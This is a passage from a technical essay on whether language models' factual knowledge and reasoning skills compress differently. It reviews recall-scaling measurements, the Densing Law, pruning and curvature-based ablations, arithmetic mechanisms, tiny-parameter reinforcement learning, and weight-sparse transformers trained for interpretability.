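Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to recall, and this trend accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Among the mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted recall better than the number in use (67% of the variation, compared with 41%). This would be expected if facts are spread over all the weights.

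Li then added release dates to the equation, using 100 models from September 2023 to June 2026. At a given size, recall rose by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.33, so there was no detectable improvement. At the upper end of that interval, a model could match the recall of a model released a year earlier and about 1.8 times its size.

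The first version of this work, from April 2026, had serious faults. Li wrote it with a coding agent in about four days and published it without review. In the LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong and found that the scoring code contradicted the paper. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that no single estimate was honest and later revised the scoring, the questions and the estimates.

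Sturb and LawrenceC refitted the trend over time with allowances for each developer and model family, and with different scoring rules. The trend stayed flat in every check and never came close to the rate at which other abilities have improved.

### The Densing Law

That faster rate comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as

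density = effective size / actual size

The effective size is the number of weights that a model from a fixed reference series would need for the same benchmark scores. They calculate it in three steps:

1. They train small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million weights, and fit a curve that predicts the loss on benchmark answers from a model's size.
2. They use well-trained public models to fit a second curve, which predicts the benchmark score from the loss.
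3. They follow both curves backwards from a model's score to an effective size, assuming that the reference model trains on a trillion tokens.

A model with 2 billion weights that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Across 29 public models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version, covering 51 models up to April 2025, puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025). At that rate, a model could match one nearly eleven times its size from a year earlier.

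Bojie Li combines the two trends by dividing a model's weights into shares for facts, for skills such as reasoning, and for command of language. Li argues that better training shrinks the shares for skills and language, but that the share for facts cannot shrink below a minimum size.

The minimum size needed to store arbitrary facts is secure because it follows from counting. The measurements support the rest of the claim less well. Li excluded facts that a model could derive, such as the names of chemical elements that follow a rule, so the result applies to the most arbitrary facts and does not show how much of a model's knowledge is arbitrary. The choice of questions also biases the result towards finding that size matters. Li sorted questions into levels by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped the roughly 15% that a weaker model got right and a stronger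 one got wrong.

A flat trend in recall does not show that the weights are full. Li found that recall depends on how often the training text states a fact. For well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, presumably because most texts that mention a bridge leave out when it opened. If newer training collections state obscure facts no more often than older ones did, recall will stay flat even in models with spare capacity. Refusals could also hide progress, since Li counts them as wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at one difficult level, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The trend excludes these closed models, but a similar rise in refusals among public models would lower their scores.

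The evidence that skills compress comes from a different kind of test. The Densing Law rests on five benchmarks that developers know well and may train for, and one of them, MMLU, is largely a test of knowledge. Li did fit the equation with release dates to scores that developers had published:

| Benchmark | Models | Monthly gain at a given size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |
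| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points |

The tests improved in the order Li's account predicts, with the most reasoning-heavy one improving fastest. But the samples are small, and the developers chose which scores to publish and how to run the tests. Sturb and LawrenceC also point out that developers may simply be spending more computation on training small models. A fairer comparison would test the same 100 models on unpublished reasoning problems, scored the same way as the factual questions.

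### Removing parts of a model

Damaging a model avoids some of these problems, because facts and skills then come from the same training. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models with up to 33 billion weights and tested what survived. Some tasks required a fact from training. Others supplied everything in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This is how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by a twentieth:

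| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 30–40% |
| Find the answer in a supplied text | 50–60% |
| Follow a supplied text that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learn a simple classification rule from examples | 60% |

Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so it does not depend on pruning. But the surviving skills are modest, and two of them mostly involve copying an answer from the prompt.

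Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of a model's weights more selectively, using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction that many texts depend on has high average curvature because each text contributes some. If a direction serves only one memorised passage, its curvature is high for that passage but hardly any for the rest, so the average is low. Merullo and colleagues calculated these averages over about 20 million tokens, then removed the directions with low average curvature from three late layers of OLMo-2, a public model with 7 billion weights.

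| Task | Score after the cut, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recital of memorised passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most for rare facts. It dropped by 78% for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries. This fits the idea that each rare fact needs its own storage, while common knowledge relies on shared mechanisms.

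The experiment measures how widely a model uses its directions, not how many bits they hold. A direction that serves only one purpose could still have a short description. The cut also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to cut by checking where cutting best suppressed memorised passages. The gradual decline across tasks fits poorly with Li's division into separate shares.

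Anyone can read out a stored fact by asking the model a question, but finding the weights that produce the answer is harder. Bojie Li cites work that located and edited individual facts in particular layers, but Merullo and colleagues think that memorised text is probably spread widely through the weights.

### Arithmetic

Arithmetic follows a one-line rule, yet the cut in that experiment damaged it even more than facts. One test problem gave Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. After the cut, the model worked out 20, 80 and 160 in the same words as before, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its plan was still correct, and only the final addition was wrong. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models solve word problems in two such stages, first forming an abstract representation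 of the operation and then computing the result.

Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may have memorised its sums, or precise calculation may depend on directions that few other tasks use. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and each answer takes at most 8 bits, so the model could memorise them all in about 40,000 weights. All pairs of numbers up to 999 would need about 5.5 million weights, less than a thousandth of this model. Training therefore puts little pressure on a large model to find the short rule for addition, as long as the numbers are small.

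*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a mechanism between a table and a rule, which it calls a bag of heuristics. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result, and their combined effects produce the answer. For 34 + 25, some neurons might raise the probability of results in the fifties and others the probability of results that end in 9, so that 59 gets the largest total increase. One actual neuron raises the probability of "5", "05" and "005", and its pattern includes results between 4 and 6. A description of such a model would resemble the list of local rules for Othello-GPT and be far longer than the addition procedure children learn.

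Newer evidence suggests a more general method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. The model places numbers on several circles, much as the small network for modular addition does, but its circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A number's position on the circle of 10, for example, gives its last digit. The model uses the same decimal mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as for plain numbers, although each of those has its own cycle. At least part of its arithmetic therefore has a much shorter description than a list of separate rules for every case would.

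Both accounts can be true. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. If they do, a short description would cover some of the model's sums, but the rest would require a long list of special cases.

### Thirteen trained numbers

The smallest figure that anyone has attached to a reasoning skill is 26 bytes. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished language model with 7.6 billion weights, and trained it further on school-level word problems from a collection called GSM8K. They changed each table of weights W according to

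W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V are derived from W and represent its strongest directions. The tables P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers share. The method resembles describing image networks with a random seed and a few coordinates, but it starts from a model that already works.

Adjusting 13 numbers, at 2 bytes each, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and adjusting 120 raised it to 95%. These gains required reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and a program rewards correct answers. When the model learned to imitate written solutions, adjusting 13 numbers raised its accuracy to only 83%. Morris and colleagues explain that a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which indicates whether the attempt succeeded. A written solution also contains many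 details of wording, which a model trained to imitate it has to learn too.

The 26 bytes describe a change to a model that already solved three quarters of the problems, so they are weak evidence of how many bytes the skill itself requires. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already be in the weights and that training changes only the style, for instance by making the answers longer. Their tables support this. In a different evaluation set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before further training, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised that to only 91.7%. Much of the original 15-point gain may therefore depend on how the problems are formatted and how the answers are extracted.

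The gains on harder problems are more impressive. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 3.3% to 16.0%, while training all the weights raised it to 20.0%. Small models improved little with such small updates, as we would expect if the updates draw on abilities the model already has. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. They tested only mathematics.

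### Compressed reasoning models

If skills had short descriptions and facts had long ones, compression should damage facts first, as Jin and colleagues found. *UniComp* (2026) found the opposite for harder skills. A pruning method called Wanda left Llama-3.1-8B with 84% of its original performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning. Another method, Minitron-Depth, left 92% and 47%. Rounding the weights did far less harm, preserving more than 97% of performance on knowledge, though one rounding method kept only 81% on reasoning.

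Part of the conflict comes from the tests. *UniComp* measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by recognizing or guessing the right option, while Jin and colleagues asked models to produce the answer. The reasoning tasks also differ. Copying from a prompt takes one step, but a long solution can fail at any of its steps, so slight damage to a skill can look like the loss of most of it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time. At 97% per step, this falls to 22%.

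The results of pruning also depend on the sample texts used to estimate which weights a model needs. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which samples of a model's own reasoning worked better than ordinary text. Xiao and colleagues found that pruned and distilled models usually have a lower density than the originals, even while newly trained small models keep improving. The damage pruning does to a skill is therefore a poor measure of how small a model with that skill could be.

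Pruned reasoning models also write more before they answer. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports these changes after pruning:

| Test | Change in accuracy | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | −1.9 points | +107% |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | −3.1 points | +15.5% |
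| AIME (competition problems) | −14.0 points | +24.8% |

The reasoning grew most on the easiest problems, so much of the extra text is probably waste, although the growth looks like the exchange of length for time in cellular automata, where a shorter table needed more steps. A pruning method designed to favour short solutions cut the text by 8% on GSM8K without loss of accuracy.

On the AIME problems, pruning also raised the share of attempts cut off at the length limit by 13.1 percentage points, almost as much as the 14-point drop in accuracy. Many of the lost points may come from solutions the model never finished, so the drop in accuracy probably overstates how much reasoning ability the pruning removed.

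## Language models trained with few connections

Pruning a trained language model shows how well it works with parts removed, but not how interpretable it could have been if trained differently on the same text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero and compared them with ordinary, or dense, transformers trained on the same Python code. If the data alone determined how complex a model's internal workings are, both kinds should have been equally hard to interpret.

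A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. In a dense model, each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the list, so training can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several unrelated concepts. Training can do much less of this when each neuron has only a few connections.

### How the training and the measurement work

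Gao and colleagues start with a dense network. After every update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It steadily reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

They then look for the part of the model that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The search has four steps:

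1. Every node gets an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the token's list.
2. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the particular input.
3. An optimiser looks for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the loss on the task below a target. The usual target is 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.
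4. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit. Its size is the number of these weights, or edges.

### A circuit with nine edges

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Suppose the model has read `print("hello` and must choose between `")` and `')`. The opening `("` is a single token, as is `('`. The circuit works as follows:

1. A neuron in the first layer gives a positive number for both `("` and `('`, and so marks where a string opens. A second neuron gives a positive number for `("` and a negative one for `('`, and so records the type of quotation mark.
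2. An attention head in a later layer uses the output of the first neuron to decide where to look. From the last token, it therefore attends to the opening quotation mark.
3. The head copies the output of the second neuron from there to the last token.
4. The sign of the copied number determines which closing mark gets the higher probability.

This account covers everything the circuit does, whereas nobody has fully explained the 432-weight network for finding the second-largest number. But the circuit's components also have other uses. They have 41 edges to the rest of the model, only nine of which are needed for this task, and some of the nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

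A second circuit shows that such an account can predict mistakes. Its task is to close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is inside another list. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Another head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when they put opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may use a similar method.

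Gao and colleagues tested this connection more directly by training a sparse model, a dense model, and simple maps that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Dense models may therefore contain some of the same simple algorithms in a form that is harder to see.

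### Smaller circuits and higher loss

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training data. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model relies on them.

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read but raises the loss. Gao and colleagues reduced both circuit size and loss by enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which gives training more possible places to put connections.

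This choice also takes bits to record. A list of the nonzero weights' positions takes about 8.1 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is. By this count, the larger and more readable network has the longer description. The requential codes for language models, by contrast, were short, but nobody could read them.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) found the same tradeoff with another kind of sparsity. Its small models, trained on TinyStories, can have many nonzero weights, but only a few neurons in each layer can be active at a time (eight of 8,192 in the main model). The paper measured readability by having a language model describe what a neuron responds to, then use that description to pick out new passages that activate it. The language model was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for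 a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one.

They then trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. The copy was fairly accurate, but each of its neurons mixed the roles of about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One neuron combined four unrelated roles, including predicting body parts after "own" and verbs after "they". In this case, the mixing came from fitting nearly the same function into fewer neurons.

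### Circuits that the model may not use

A small circuit can perform a task without being the one the full model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

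Drori also ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned such a rule. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. In other circuits, some nodes worked differently than they do in the full model.

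The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81% of sentences whose two names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second method. Many of the extracted circuits did, and they failed on those sentences.

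Drori attributes the problem to the search, not the sparse training. The search switches off thousands of nodes at once, and can select a set whose combined effects produce the right answer. Drori set these nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made the problem worse. A stricter search could shrink or widen the 16-fold difference, but nobody has yet repeated the comparison with one. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because that circuit correctly predicted errors in the full model.

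### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test whether a short description can state when each nonzero weight matters, instead of searching for circuits. Their program sets a weight to zero, records where the model's predictions change most, and shows those passages to another language model. That model writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions that return true or false for each token. For example, one function returns true only for the words "import" and "from".

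To test a function f, the program removes the weight everywhere except where f is true, and measures how much of the damage this undoes:

recovery(f) = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where f is true − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

The "inverse" is the recovery when the program keeps the weight only where f is false. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping it only where f is true reduces the increase to 0.0001, so the recovery is 90%. Keeping it only where f is false reduces the increase to 0.0009, so the inverse is 10%. A weight counts as interpretable if the recovery is at least 75%, the inverse is at most 25%, and f is true at no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excludes descriptions that succeed by covering nearly all tokens.

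A function might still fit only the text it was based on, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each one on new text. In their strictest test, a weight had to pass reliably on average across ten more samples.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
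| Pythia-70m (dense, mixed text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories are the best comparison because they share their data and architecture. Between these two, sparse training raised the share of interpretable weights about sixfold. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the order of the four models.

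Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the best model. Some probably have a simple role that the test misses, because its functions mostly depend on a token and its immediate neighbours and can't easily express a condition like "inside an unfinished string". In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed. Passing shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation, but this overstates the result because they count the zeros as understood, and zeros contribute nothing to the model's computation.

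### The cost of training

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this difference comes from hardware. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply full blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units better suited to scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than widely used models have.

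Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached much the same assessment a year later in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks. They judge that the method can make networks substantially more readable and that larger networks improve the trade-off between ability and readability. They list unstable training and the difficulty of scaling as the method's main limitations. They also accept that Gao and colleagues confirmed the circuits are necessary and sufficient by switching nodes off, which seems too generous given Drori's results.

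Other researchers are trying to reduce the disadvantages of training with few connections. Mack (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, limits the number of active features instead of the number of weights, and reports a "manageable interpretability tax" for a model the size of GPT-2. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished GPT-2 and replace each of 48 tables of weights with the product of two sparse tables. After a little further training, their version had a loss of 3.44 on web text, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights (26.77 million). The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch, not counting the text used to train the original GPT-2.

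Switching off the circuits found in the converted model harmed its performance on all four tasks, so the model depended on them. On two of those tasks, the model trained from scratch did not depend on the circuits found in it, since switching them off did almost no harm.

### What the lost ability consists of

These experiments refute the idea that the data alone determine how tangled a model is. Models trained in different ways on the same data differed greatly in readability, even at the same loss. Some of the difference may reflect the choice of measurement, since Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are less tangled than many researchers had assumed. But the difference appears in measurements of circuits, neurons and single weights.

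The result is much less informative about natural text. The 20 original tasks each have two possible answers and mostly follow simple rules of Python. Other language models wrote the training code, and more than a quarter of it consists, by design, of simple, repetitive idioms. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Korznikov and colleagues say that their models are too small to represent much knowledge of the world. None of the tests involves anything like the facts about balloons, which are central to the pessimists' case.

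Gao and colleagues gave their sparse models a full table that stores, for each of 2,048 tokens, how likely each token is to come next, so the sparse weights do not have to store common pairs. The table has about 4.2 million entries, which are arbitrary, but anyone can look up what each one means.

The pessimists can reply that sparse models become readable by losing ability. On this view, they lose the ability to model the parts of the data that follow no simple pattern, such as rare facts, exceptions and habits of style, which a model can store only with many more connections. Two findings fit this view. When Gao and colleagues trained on more text, the loss fell but the circuits generally grew. The two sparse versions of GPT-2 also ended with almost the same loss despite being produced in very different ways, which suggests that the number of connections limited their performance. Both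 findings are weak evidence, because neither group trained long enough to show what the best possible sparse model could do. Gao and colleagues consider it possible that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

The alternative is that researchers are still bad at training sparse models. Many neurons in the models of Gao and colleagues stop responding to anything, and the program probably explores too few arrangements of connections. Korznikov and colleagues found that a modest increase in size can make up for much stricter sparsity. Across 35 models, the loss followed

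loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the relative width of the layers and K is the number of neurons that may be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3%, and layers 2.3 times as wide bring it back down. If this also held for harder text, the lost ability would be recoverable at a tolerable price. So far it holds only for children's stories.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by using training text whose rule-based and random parts are known in advance. Half the text could follow short rules, such as modular addition or the nesting of brackets. The other half could state random facts about imaginary people, like the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li generated. Researchers would train dense and sparse models on this mixture with increasing amounts of computation and record the loss on each half separately. The sparse models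 would need enough nonzero weights to store all the facts, because otherwise they would fail for lack of capacity.

If the sparse models did worse than the dense models on both the rules and the facts, the training method would be at fault, because the rules are known to have a simple form. If they matched the dense models on the rules but still did worse on the facts however long they trained, the irregular part of the data would explain the gap. Nobody can label these two parts of natural text in advance, but researchers could still train sparse models until they match a strong dense model and check whether the circuits stay small. The main obstacle is computation, since a sparse counterpart to even a modest dense model would take at least a hundred times as much computation to train.
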